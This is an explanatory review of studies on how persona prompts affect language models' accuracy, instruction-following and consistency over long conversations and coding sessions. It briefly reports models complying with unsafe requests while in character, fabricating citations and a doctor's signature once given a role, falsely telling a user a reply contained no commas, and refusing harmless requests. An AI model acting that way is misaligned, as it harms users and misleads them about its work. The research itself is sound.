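Suppose a model gets 70 questions right in each of two settings, but only 60 of them are the same. Its accuracy has not changed, but 80 different questions were answered correctly in at least one setting, so its instability is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. Over all 48 settings, Qwen2.5-7B's instability was 58%, even though its accuracy differed by only about one point on average between two settings.

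The 58% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single slip in 48 settings is enough to count a question as unstable. Models also vary without a persona, and the measure doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the persona. It is safer to conclude that a ranking of personas from one prompt format may not hold in another. Hu and colleagues' 3.6-point loss is well above the one-point variation in the same model, so ordinary differences in wording probably don't explain it. However, none of the 48 settings used their method of comparing letter probabilities.

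### Turning the persona off

If a persona helps with some questions and hurts with others, it can be used selectively. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, found that role-play prompts worsened Llama 3's reasoning on 7 of 12 datasets. They had the model answer each question with and without a persona, then used a language model to pick the better answer. This improved the results but required at least two answers to every question.

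Hu and colleagues' method, called PRISM, makes the choice before the model answers. Building it takes five steps:

1. The model writes questions that suit each of the 12 personas.
2. It answers each question with the persona and without it.
3. It compares the two answers twice, with their order swapped. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
4. The researchers train a gate, a small network that reads the question's activation after the model's first layer and estimates how likely the persona is to win.
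5. They train an adapter, a small set of added weights, to produce the winning answers without any persona prompt.

The gate turns the adapter on for a question if its estimate is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the original model answers. Step 3 uses a double comparison because models that rated answers one at a time gave higher ratings to long ones. Mistral-7B chose its own maths-persona answers in 68 of 100 cases, although an independent judge's ratings for maths fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with that persona.

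On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised the MT-Bench average from 7.56 to 7.76 and left MMLU accuracy at 71.7%. It preserved the MMLU score by using a gate that sent about 94% of MMLU questions to the original model, with the adapter off. In the two reasoning-distilled models, the gate sent more than 97% of all questions to the original model, so the adapter was almost never on.

Predicting when a persona will help is difficult. Zheng and colleagues tried several automatic ways to pick the best of their 162 roles for each question, and most did little better than picking at random. The problem is easier for PRISM's gate, which can often choose correctly by distinguishing kinds of task, such as a multiple-choice question and a request for an email. Even so, its final accuracy on training data was only 68.8%, compared with 53% for always leaving the persona off.

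PRISM therefore protects accuracy by dropping the persona on questions where it would make the answers worse. People who add an expert role only to get better answers lose nothing by this, but it is a serious problem for people who need the persona itself. For example, a Socratic tutor with such a gate might revert to the default assistant and give the answer whenever a student asked a factual question. Hu and colleagues tested answer quality, knowledge and refusals but not persona consistency, so it is unclear how much of any persona PRISM preserves.

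Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried a different remedy, in which models answered without a persona and then revised the answer in character. In models with at least 70 billion parameters, this reduced the harm from irrelevant names and colours in the persona. But they ran into a similar problem, because the models tended to stick to their first answers, and personas that should have known less, such as an uneducated person, no longer reliably did worse.

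## Does a persona prompt make a model worse at following explicit instructions?

A role in the prompt seems to make models much worse at following explicit rules about length, wording and format. In the best evidence, the loss is 17 to 30 percentage points, far more than most of the MMLU losses under expert personas. Another study found gains of 11 to 15 points, but its models scored so badly without a persona that the gains are hard to interpret. Both studies use rules that a program can check.

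### Rules a program can check

The standard test of this kind is IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 541 prompts combines a task with one or more rules, drawn from 25 types. A rule might require at least 400 words, all lowercase letters, no commas, a certain keyword three times, or an exact closing phrase. A program checks the reply against each rule, so the test needs no judge model.

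IFEval scores come in several versions. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as passed only if the reply obeys all its rules, while instruction-level accuracy counts each rule separately. Strict scoring checks the reply as written. Loose scoring also passes a reply that would obey the rule if its asterisks for bold text, its first line or its last line were removed. This keeps a reply from failing because of an opening like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a reply that exceeded its word limit. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the harshest version (prompt-level, strict) and 85.4% on the most lenient (instruction-level, loose).

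Models have improved since then. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports instruction-level scores above 90% for 10 of the 21 models tested.

### The same request with and without a role

Ji and colleagues took logs of real conversations in which a user gave a chatbot a role and then asked for something substantial. They discarded requests that made no sense without the role and wrote each remaining request with and without a phrase such as "as a data scientist". They added the same one to three rules to both versions, drawing on 15 of IFEval's rule types and avoiding contradictory combinations. This gave about 1,340 pairs per model. In the published examples, the role is in the user's message, next to the rules, not in a system prompt.

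The conversations ran for up to five turns with a simulated user, and the two versions could diverge after the first turn. This probably doesn't affect the rule scores, because the analysis covers about 33,000 rule checks, which is the number expected if only one reply per conversation was checked. That reply was presumably the first.

The table shows prompt-level strict accuracy next to expert depth, a judge model's score from 1 to 5 for expert-level reasoning.

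| Model | Strict accuracy, no role | Strict accuracy, role | Expert depth, no role | Expert depth, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | 2.56 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | 2.84 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | 2.93 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 3.26 | 3.25 |
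| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 1.99 | 2.04 |

All eight models followed explicit instructions less accurately when given a persona prompt. Larger Qwen models lost slightly more accuracy than smaller ones. None of the eight is among today's strongest models, which may do better.

The models' scores were also closer together with a role, ranging from 52% to 60%, compared with 75% to 89% without one. Perhaps some combinations of request and rule are too hard for almost any model that has a role. Ji and colleagues give no figures for each type of rule, but they report that scores fell most for rules about the body of the reply, such as keywords, forbidden words and length, and less for rules about titles and section labels.

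Expert depth rose by almost one point in the four Qwen models, which the researchers express as 18 to 20 percentage points. It rose less in GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and did not change significantly in Claude or Llama. In one example of a gain, the request was for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model's answer described a generic prediction pipeline. When the request included "as a data scientist", the answer also included a warning that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, and its expert depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

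### A request that forbids commas

In another pair, the user asks for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that finds German mentions of a 13th-month salary, and says the response must not contain commas.

Without a role, the model replied with the pattern and nothing else. The reply had no commas, so it passed.

With the role of "analyst", the model opened with "As an analyst, I will provide a regular expression". It then gave the pattern, explained its parts and added a usage note. The reply failed the instruction to avoid commas because it contained four. In the note, the model told the user that the pattern "does not include commas as per your instruction", so it had applied the rule only to the pattern. The reply would probably have failed under loose scoring too, since one of the commas was in the explanation in the middle.

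A rule like this allows no errors. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of models that reason before they answer, notes that a single stray token can break an exact rule.

The reply that passed was still not a good one, because its pattern, as printed, would find "13. Gehalt" and "13. Monats-Gehalt" but miss "13. Monatsgehalt", the usual German spelling. IFEval's program only counts commas, so it cannot detect this.

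### Which of the results hold up?

The best-supported result is that a role makes models worse at following explicit rules. All eight models showed this loss, and a program scored the replies. Longer replies don't seem to be the cause, even though the analyst's commas came with extra prose. Ji and colleagues compared the odds of obeying a rule with and without a role. The odds ratio was 0.124, where 1 would mean no effect, and 0.127 after they adjusted for reply length. GPT, Claude and Gemini also lost accuracy, although a role lengthened their replies much less than Qwen's.

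The study has no control with an irrelevant phrase in place of the role, so we can't tell how much of the loss any added phrase would cause. A few neutral words seem unlikely to cause a 25-point drop, but irrelevant names and favourite colours did lower accuracy in other experiments.

A different test, IFBench, provides some support. It also checks whether a reply follows constraints exactly. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models fictional characters to play, the models scored below the no-persona baseline in most rounds of conversation.

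The gains in expertise are real but uncertain in size. All four judge models that Ji and colleagues compared gave higher scores to replies written with a role, by 0.05 to 0.37 points for expert depth and 0.49 to 0.63 for completeness. The comparison used 200 pairs of replies, all by Qwen3.5-397B. On those pairs, the original judge's estimate of the gain in depth was only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for the same model on the full set. Adjusting for reply length also reduced the gains across the Qwen models, from 0.97 to 0.36 for depth and from 0.69 to 0.21 for completeness.

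Ji and colleagues also measured specifics that nothing in the conversation supported, such as statistics, citations and named institutions. The judge did not check whether these were true. In one case, the model refused to write a medical case study until it was given the role of "Medical Researcher", then produced a detailed one with unsupported citations and a doctor's approval signature. On average, a role lowered the Qwen models' score for avoiding such specifics by only 0.06 points, and by a statistically insignificant 0.009 after adjustment for length.

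This adjustment needs careful interpretation because the role made the replies longer. Ji and colleagues conclude that a role leads the model to elaborate more, which gives it more chances to add unsupported detail. A user who assigns a role still gets the longer reply, including any unsupported detail in it.

The judges disagreed on the accuracy of claims about the subject, as they did on consistency about the task. Qwen and Gemini rated responses with a role as slightly more accurate, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated them as less accurate. We can't conclude much about personas from either measure until the judges agree.

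### The opposite result from editing neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, found that all ten personas they tried improved IFEval scores. The personas were high and low versions of each Big Five personality trait. The researchers created them by changing the model's internal values rather than by prompting, using a method from Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*.

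Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has thousands of units called neurons, which process one token's vector at a time. Deng and colleagues' method works in three steps:

1. The model answers questions about everyday situations, first with a prompt to be high in a trait and then with a prompt to be low in it.
2. For each neuron, the researchers calculate δ, the share of tokens on which it is active in the first case minus the share in the second. Neurons with δ above 10% count as high-trait neurons, and those below −10% as low-trait neurons.
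3. To make the model high in the trait without a prompt, they raise the values of the high-trait neurons and stop the low-trait neurons from going above zero. To make it low in the trait, they do the reverse.

For a neuron with original value n, the raised value is

n′ = n + γ · a₉₅ · f(δ)

where a₉₅ is close to the top of the neuron's normal range, f gives more weight to neurons that distinguish the trait well, and γ is the control strength. In Llama-3-8B, the method identified about 20,000 neurons.

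Chen and colleagues' main comparison covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The no-persona baseline was the same model with no neurons changed, given identical prompts. On average, the ten personas raised strict IFEval accuracy by 10.9 to 15.1 points. All ten lowered accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Low extraversion lowered it most, by 39.5 points, which would take the four models' average from about 62% to 22%.

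They conclude that personas help with instructions and harm reasoning, and suggest choosing a persona for each question. Their method finds the most similar earlier question and recommends every persona that got it right. On IFEval, this scored 63.0%, compared with 62.5% for the best single persona. But an answer counts as correct if any recommended persona would succeed, so even that small gain assumes somebody can pick the right persona. The test also had only 54 prompts.

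### Why do the two studies disagree?

The most obvious difference is the type of persona. "Analyst" implies replies with context and explanation, which can conflict with a rule. High openness implies much less about format, and changing neurons adds no text that could conflict with the rules.

That might explain a smaller loss, but not a gain. Deng and colleagues ran IFEval themselves, using the same method on the same Llama-3-8B. Eight of the ten personas lowered strict accuracy, by up to 5.2 points, and the other two raised it by 0.4 points or less.

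Different baselines are a more likely explanation. Without a persona, Llama-3-8B scored 39.9% in Chen and colleagues' study and 75.8% in Deng and colleagues' older one. Even its best persona score in Chen and colleagues' study, 62.5%, was well below Deng and colleagues' baseline. The Qwen models show a similar gap between Chen and colleagues' figures and Qi and colleagues' figures, with 44.6% against 80.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 41.4% against 86.7% for Qwen2.5-14B.

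Some of this gap could come from scoring. Qi and colleagues report instruction-level accuracy, while Chen and colleagues say only that they used the strict evaluator. But when Zhou and colleagues introduced the test, prompt-level and instruction-level scores differed by 7 points for GPT-4 and 13 for a weaker model, much less than the 36 to 45 points here.

Something in the newer study's set-up therefore probably lowered the baseline. For example, the models may have lacked their usual chat formatting or kept generating text after finishing their answers. Changing the neurons could then have raised scores by making the output more like an ordinary reply, whatever the personality. This is a guess, but it would explain why opposite personalities produced such similar gains. If high openness helped a model to follow instructions, low openness should probably have made it worse at doing so. The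 problem seems mostly limited to IFEval, because Llama-3-8B's scores on school maths problems were much closer in the two studies (72.2% and 77.9%).

The age of the models is a weaker explanation. Chen and colleagues used models from 2024, but so did Deng and colleagues, and the largest loss in Ji and colleagues' study was in Llama-3.3-70B, also from 2024.

Chen and colleagues do not report their control strength, which might explain their very large BBH losses. In Deng and colleagues' tests, by contrast, no persona lowered scores by more than 4.1 points on maths problems or 7.0 on common-sense questions. It is unclear why written roles lowered scores by 17 to 30 points while changing neurons lowered them by at most 5. The personas, requests and models all differed, and neither study tried both methods on the same prompts.

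For now, the April 2026 gains are weak evidence that a persona helps a properly working model follow rules. The gains Dong and colleagues reported from contrastive decoding are a separate matter, because their method amplified the system prompt, which included the rules.

### Better models can still face a trade-off

Comparisons between models can make it look as though there is no trade-off. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on 600 customer queries from real businesses. The system prompts described five kinds of support agent and set detailed rules. For instance, an IT agent had to open with empathy, stay under 100 words and end with a follow-up question. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the violations and judged whether each answer was correct.

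Models that broke fewer rules were usually more accurate. GPT-5 had the fewest violations (660) and answered 88% of queries correctly, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most (1,330) and answered 76% correctly. Across all 13 configurations, the correlation between violations and accuracy works out to about −0.72. o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini were exceptions. o4-mini followed the rules fairly well but answered only 78% of queries correctly, largely because it declined to answer 16% of them. GPT-4.1-mini broke many more rules than o4-mini but answered 86% correctly.

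The correlation may partly result from the paper's definition of a correct answer, which requires following all the instructions, although the judge's prompt for correctness omits this requirement. But better training could also plausibly improve both abilities. More computation apparently can, since Gemini 2.5 Flash broke fewer rules and was slightly more accurate when it reasoned before answering.

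These results don't show how much a persona hurts performance, because every configuration had one. Measuring that requires testing the same model with and without a persona, as Ji and colleagues did. Their results support both claims. Gemini 3 Flash beat Qwen3.5-4B on rule-following and expert depth, both with and without a role. In both models, though, adding the role increased expert depth and reduced rule-following. A company could therefore improve on both measures by switching to a better model and still face the same trade-off when it writes the prompt.

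Qi and colleagues found a related trade-off in the opposite direction, in which adding rules made models worse at the task. They took problems that a model had already solved and turned five features of its correct answer, such as its length or a word it contained, into explicit rules. Although its original answers already met these rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then failed 3% of the maths problems, 7% of the coding problems and 15% of the questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1-mini failed almost half of the coding problems it had previously solved.

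These figures overstate the harm from the rules. The test includes only problems that the model got right the first time, so any change to the prompt can only lower the score. When the researchers reworded the maths problems at greater length without adding rules, Qwen2.5-7B failed 7.3% of them. With the rules it failed 13.5%, so the rules account for about 6 percentage points of the failures.

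## What happens to the persona and the task in a long conversation?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the fullest test of whether a model's work improves as its persona fades. Some of their results suggest that it does, but the cause is hard to isolate because models without a persona declined.

### One conversation, many test questions

The study covered seven models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, ranging from 4 to 49 billion parameters. Each model played eight fictional characters and also ran without a persona. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in role even if someone asked whether it was an AI.

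Each dialogue had 102 user messages, either all interview questions or all task requests. GPT-4o wrote the interview questions, which were meant for getting to know someone, such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The task requests were messages that real people had sent to chatbots, such as ones asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. With two orderings of the messages, there were 36 dialogues per model.

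The researchers then cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points:

kᵢ = ⌊i · t / (n − 1)⌋, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

Here t is the number of rounds, n is the number of cuts, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 102 rounds and ten cuts, the cuts fall at rounds 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on up to 102. Each shortened dialogue preceded every question in several test sets, so the model answered the same question with no history, with 11 rounds of history, and so on.

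Reusing the same 36 dialogues saves a lot of computing. It requires 3,672 replies per model, whereas a fresh dialogue for each of the 294 prompts in one test set, under all 36 conditions, would require 10,584 dialogues and more than a million replies. It also makes the comparison cleaner, because the questions at round 90 are no harder than those at round 0, and no test question stays in the history to influence the next one.

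The results for each combination of model, character and dialogue type come from only two dialogues. If the model slips out of character at round 5, the slip remains in the conversation history at every later test point. A few task messages, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", are especially likely to cause such a slip.

The longest dialogues had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model. All fitted within the models' context limits, so the persona prompt never dropped out. These dialogues were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, so the later test points are a stress test rather than ordinary use.

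### Interviews and task dialogues

The type of dialogue made a large difference to some measures and little to others:

| Measure, for models with a persona | Interview dialogues | Task dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Character ratings of replies within the dialogue | Significantly lower only in the final rounds | Lower from round 7 onwards |
| Answers to test questions about the character | Lower at every later point | Lower at every later point |
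| Quality on general instructions | Rises to the no-persona baseline | Rises, then falls, as the baseline also does |
| IFBench accuracy | Mostly below baseline, no clear trend | Mostly below baseline, slow decline |
| Refusal of unsafe requests | Rises to the baseline or above | Rises towards the baseline |
| Refusal of safe requests | Rises | Falls |

The paper plots most of these results without listing the values, so the sizes given here are approximate. In the task dialogues, the character ratings fell by up to about two points on a five-point scale. The dialogue types still differed when plotted against the number of tokens instead of rounds, so longer replies in one type do not explain the difference.

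The model may have kept its character better in the task dialogues than those ratings suggest. When the researchers asked questions about the character's life and expertise, the answers got worse over time, but to a similar degree after both types of dialogue. The model playing Lestat might therefore stop writing recipes like a vampire well before it loses the ability to talk about being one. This is of little help for a tutor, because students mostly ask about the subject and the tutor has to be Socratic without being prompted.

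The models stayed coherent as the characters faded. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program to find groups of words that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one. One group for Gaston, the hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, was "Gaston" and "fights", while a typical group for replies without a persona was "As", "an" and "AI". After a full dialogue, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing groups (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%). The researchers suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona description. This explanation depends on how models use the system prompt.

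### Two measures of the task

The general instructions are ordinary requests, such as converting a decimal number to binary. A judge model compared each answer with a reference answer and picked the better one. Models with a persona began up to about 10 percentage points below the baseline. They caught up in the interviews, and in both dialogue types they scored significantly higher at every later point than at round 0, even after the late decline in the task dialogues.

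But the judge was unreliable on this measure, agreeing with a human rater on only 58% of 50 choices (kappa 0.12). Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute the low agreement to pairs in which both answers were equally good, which is plausible. Random errors would tend to hide a trend rather than create one. However, a judge that preferred answers that looked like an ordinary assistant's would give higher scores as the character faded, even if the answers didn't improve. The rubric should have pushed scores the other way, because it favored in-character answers in close cases.

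IFBench avoids this problem because a program checks the answers. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because models were overfitting a small set of familiar constraints, like those in IFEval. According to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), it has 58 new kinds of constraint, covering word counts, formatting, copying and manipulating words and sentences. One prompt requires at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Some of the constraints are contrived, but a model is less likely to have been trained on them.

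On IFBench, the characters averaged about 23% to 25%, no more than about four points below the baseline. That gap is small compared with the losses Ji and colleagues found for professional roles, but it is a sizeable share of such a low score. The decline in the task dialogues was even smaller, and at most test points accuracy did not differ significantly from its value at round 0.

### Does the persona compete with the task?

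Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that keeping a persona trades off against following instructions. Their clearest evidence is that at round 0, before the conversation starts, models with a persona already did worse on general instructions than the same models without one. Neither conversation length nor a change of topic can explain that difference.

The evidence from later rounds is harder to interpret. Performance on general instructions rose during the interviews, as expected if the persona and the task compete, but the rise was already significant at round 11, when the character ratings within the interviews had barely changed. Answers about the character and scores on the personality questionnaire had worsened by then, so the persona may have been weakening in ways those ratings didn't capture.

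IFBench shows no such recovery. If fading personas freed the models to follow instructions, accuracy should have risen towards the baseline in the interviews, and it only fluctuated. In the task dialogues the two did converge, but because the baseline got worse. The cost of a persona at round t is

cost(t) = baseline score(t) − persona score(t)

and it shrinks if either score moves towards the other. Suppose the baseline falls from 27% to 24% while the model with a persona stays at 24%. The cost drops from three points to zero, yet nobody using the persona gets a better answer.

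Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the baseline falls because the task dialogues keep changing the subject, which distracts the model, whereas the interviews stick to one theme. They did not test this. Running task dialogues on a single topic would help to separate the effect of changing subjects from the effect of length.

The study therefore supports the claim that having a persona lowers task performance at the start of a conversation. It gives weaker support to the claim that this effect disappears because the persona fades.

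Both problems were less severe in larger models. The researchers grouped the models into three sizes (the smaller model in each family, the larger one, and Gemini). With each step up in size, the gap between persona and baseline narrowed by about 8.9 points on general instructions and 1.5 on IFBench. Significant gaps remained in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, but the trend suggests they may be smaller in today's leading models.

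### Losing the character can make a model safer

For refusals, reverting to the default assistant was partly an improvement. The researchers tested refusals with XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with similar-sounding harmless ones, such as "How do I kill a python script?" At round 0, models with a persona complied with more of the dangerous requests than the baseline did. When asked about hurting someone, Gemma 3 as Lestat initially offered advice in the vampire's voice, but it refused after 102 rounds of interview.

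On average, the refusal rate for unsafe requests rose from about 60% to about 90%. This result is more reliable than the one for general instructions, because the judge agreed with a human on 98% of refusals (kappa 0.96).

Refusals of harmless requests became more common during the interviews and remained more common than in models without a persona, which does not fit a simple return to the baseline. Some refusals were in character. Gemini as Juno, a sarcastic teenager, would not give out Minnie Mouse's address because she was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". Others resembled the default assistant's most cautious refusals. Gemma as Mary Sibley, a witch, helped to stage a massacre for a television show at round 0 but refused at round 102.

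### Coding sessions and a filler control

Coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands, often work for hours in one session without the user assigning them a character. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the default assistant keeps its manner in such sessions. They collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors and compared 23 models from 10 organizations using one of those sessions, which had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

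At 12 points in that session, they copied the context, asked a question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so the questions didn't affect the session. The main comparison used five questions, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0, for simply naming a favourite, to 3, for disclaiming personal preferences.

Any long context might change a model's answers, so the researchers also ran every question after meaningless filler text, with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the real context. The difference is the drift gap:

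drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

A positive gap means the content of the session, not just its length, moved the model away from the default manner. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, the gap was zero in 21 of the 22 models tested.

On the five main questions, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among models measured at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. A model can have a gap near zero without keeping the default manner. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already expressing preferences and could not drift much further.

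Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the session, and the other 22 models received it as if it were their own history. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model picks up the manner of a transcript, and is weaker evidence of whether the model would drift during its own work. In the dialogues with fictional characters, by contrast, each model continued from its own earlier replies.

The timing also suggests imitation rather than gradual decay. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.68 by step 25. In a larger test with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. A shuffled or unrelated session had about the same effect as the real one. Long sessions may be no worse than short ones in this respect.

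The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For Sonnet 5, the main judge gave an average gap of 0.165, while the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The gap also varies widely among newer models. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

### Compaction and the anchor prompt

When a session outgrows the space available, coding agents compress the earlier part, a step called compaction. This did not appear to clear away the cause of the drift. Across 169 compactions, the drift gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019), which was within the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no change.

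The researchers could have missed a short-lived reset, at least in the main session, because they took the later measurement there 100 steps after each compaction. Some models had initially drifted within 25 steps.

A short inserted exchange, the anchor prompt, worked much better. It consists of two user messages with scripted replies, about 78 tokens in total. The first message describes the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user. The second is a request for a single-line command, with an example. On Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 with nothing inserted and 2.91 with the anchor. The score with the anchor stayed near the maximum even when about 100 further messages came between the anchor and the question.

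That result is less impressive than it looks, because the anchor states that the model has no preferences, which practically answers the test's questions about them. Exchanges in the same format about unrelated matters, such as converting units, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16. Stating the anchor's instructions both before the session and just before the question gave a score of 2.99.

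The anchor also changed models that had not drifted. It raised Opus 4.1's persona score to 2.77, compared with 0.88 after filler. So it seems to impose a manner of answering, whether or not the model had that manner before. Similarly, a higher persona score after a scheduled reminder does not prove that the reminder reversed any drift.

### What happened to the work

Ding and colleagues looked for practical harm by asking for one shell command with no introduction and no formatting marks. A program checked the replies. The four Claude models in the main comparison obeyed less often after real sessions than after filler, and wrote much longer replies:

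| Model | Drift gap | Fall in compliance | Typical reply length, compared with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 52.9 points | 2.3 times |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 20.3 points | 6.8 times |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 37.9 points | 7.5 times |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 17.5 points | 7.9 times |

The compliance figures cover three sessions, and the other columns cover the main one. Haiku drifted the most and lost the most compliance, which fits with drift harming task performance. But Opus 4.1 lost 17.5 points with no measured drift, and its replies grew the most. The session may have affected manner and format separately, with neither causing the other.

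Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, though several wrote far longer replies. Models followed exact instructions more reliably, and the session made no difference when Sonnet 4.6 had to give a single word or a fixed piece of code.

The anchor helped with formatting, but again not because of the persona. On four other strict formats, Sonnet 5 passed 82.1% of tests with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the exchange about unit conversion. Most failures were correct answers wrapped in unwanted formatting marks.

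The session helped with the coding itself. At 25 points in the main session, the researchers had three models continue the work and compared the details of each model's next command with the original agent's. All three models came closer with the real context than with an equally long context from an unrelated task. In Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was 0.324 when the recent work matched the task at hand and 0.024 when it did not. Ding and colleagues sensibly attribute the advantage to useful information in the context, such as file names and error messages, rather than to the drift. When they counted missing or unreadable commands as failures, the advantage remained statistically significant in only one of the three models.

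They also gave Sonnet 4.6 four new tasks, with and without the old session in its context. In a first run, one task took 5.6 times as long per turn with the session. Over three runs the ratio was 0.91, and the four tasks showed no consistent effect. With so few tasks and runs, they could easily have missed a moderate loss of coding ability.

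## Why does a system prompt lose influence?

The simplest explanation is dilution, meaning that the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text the model attends to as the conversation grows. Experiments on small models support this for the model's activations, but there is much less evidence that dilution makes personas fade in real conversations.

### The arithmetic of dilution

In terms of the attention weights αⱼ, a head's attention share is:

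share = Σ αⱼ, over every token j in the system prompt

If an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, the system prompt's share would equal its fraction of the tokens. A 100-token prompt would get 50% of the attention in a 200-token text and 5% in a 2,000-token text.

Real attention heads favour some tokens over others, but favouring the prompt by a fixed factor only delays dilution. Suppose a head gives each token of a 100-token prompt ten times the weight of any other token. The prompt's share of attention is then 1,000 / (1,000 + 100), or 91%, when the context is 200 tokens long, and 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,900), or 34%, at 2,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens it is 5%.

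### Attention and obedience fall together

Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in 12 conversations with Llama 2 7B, and plotted it for one head in the 24th layer. The share stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the share would have declined smoothly no matter who wrote them, so dilution alone does not explain the pattern.

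The researchers say this shows only that falling attention and drift occur together. The evidence for a link is weaker still because they measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, and one attention head may not be typical.

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of attention that three open models gave the system prompt in five-turn conversations, averaged over all heads and layers. The share fell from turn to turn. GLM-4-9B gave the system prompt a larger share than Llama 3.1 8B in the first three turns and a smaller one after that. Obedience followed the same pattern in conversations whose turns built on one another. GLM obeyed every rule in the first turn in 66.6% of these conversations, compared with 62.9% for Llama, but it obeyed every rule through all five turns in only 3.7%, compared with 6.7% for Llama.

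The match is striking, but three models are too few to establish a general relationship, and something else, such as training, could have changed both attention and obedience. Li and colleagues found that the system prompt received a larger share of attention in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which was trained on human feedback, than in the base version, although the share still fell.

### The cone argument

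Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the flat stretches and the drops. The vectors for the system prompt's tokens point in similar directions, so they fit inside a narrow cone. An attention head adds vectors with positive weights, and any such sum of vectors from the cone also lies inside it. If the rest of the model's arithmetic also keeps vectors in the cone, everything the model writes will stay in or near it.

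The user's tokens come from outside the model and can point in new directions. Each new direction widens the cone needed to hold the whole conversation, so the prompt's original cone takes up a shrinking part of it. This would explain why the user's messages reduce the share while the model's own words do not.

The argument depends on strong simplifications:

- It leaves out the neurons and the normalization steps that rescale activations between operations.
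- It feeds the model's final vector straight back in as the next token, whereas a real model has to choose a token from its vocabulary.
- It assumes that the attention heads' matrices never move an arrow out of the cone.
- One of its two results for user messages treats their tokens as random directions.

Under that last assumption, the cone almost certainly fills the whole space once there are about four user tokens for every entry in a vector. The 70B model's vectors have 8,192 entries, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times as many as the model can handle. Some widening would happen much sooner. But the argument relies on the sizes of cones, without any calculation of attention weights, so it is better read as an illustration of the pattern than a derivation.

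### Two prompts followed by the same text

Attention weights don't show how much a prompt changes what the model computes. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this more directly:

1. Take two prompts, such as a sentence about rain in Paris and the same sentence about snow.
2. Put the same human-written passage after each.
3. Run the model on both texts and compare its activations (also called hidden states) at the same point in the passage.

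Both runs use the same passage, so any difference in the activations must come from the prompts. If the model had written its own continuations, differences between the two texts would have changed the activations even if the prompts no longer had any direct effect.

The difference shrank roughly as a power of t, the number of tokens since the prompt:

difference ∝ t^(−α)

A larger α means a faster decline. Attention spread evenly over a long text would by itself bring α close to 1. Beyond the first layers, trained models had an α of about 0.55 to 0.7. At 0.6, the difference falls to 66% of its previous size each time the distance from the prompt doubles, and to 25% when the distance grows tenfold. The rate of decline hardly depended on how different the prompts were. In a late layer of Pythia-160M, a very small open model, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a one-word change.

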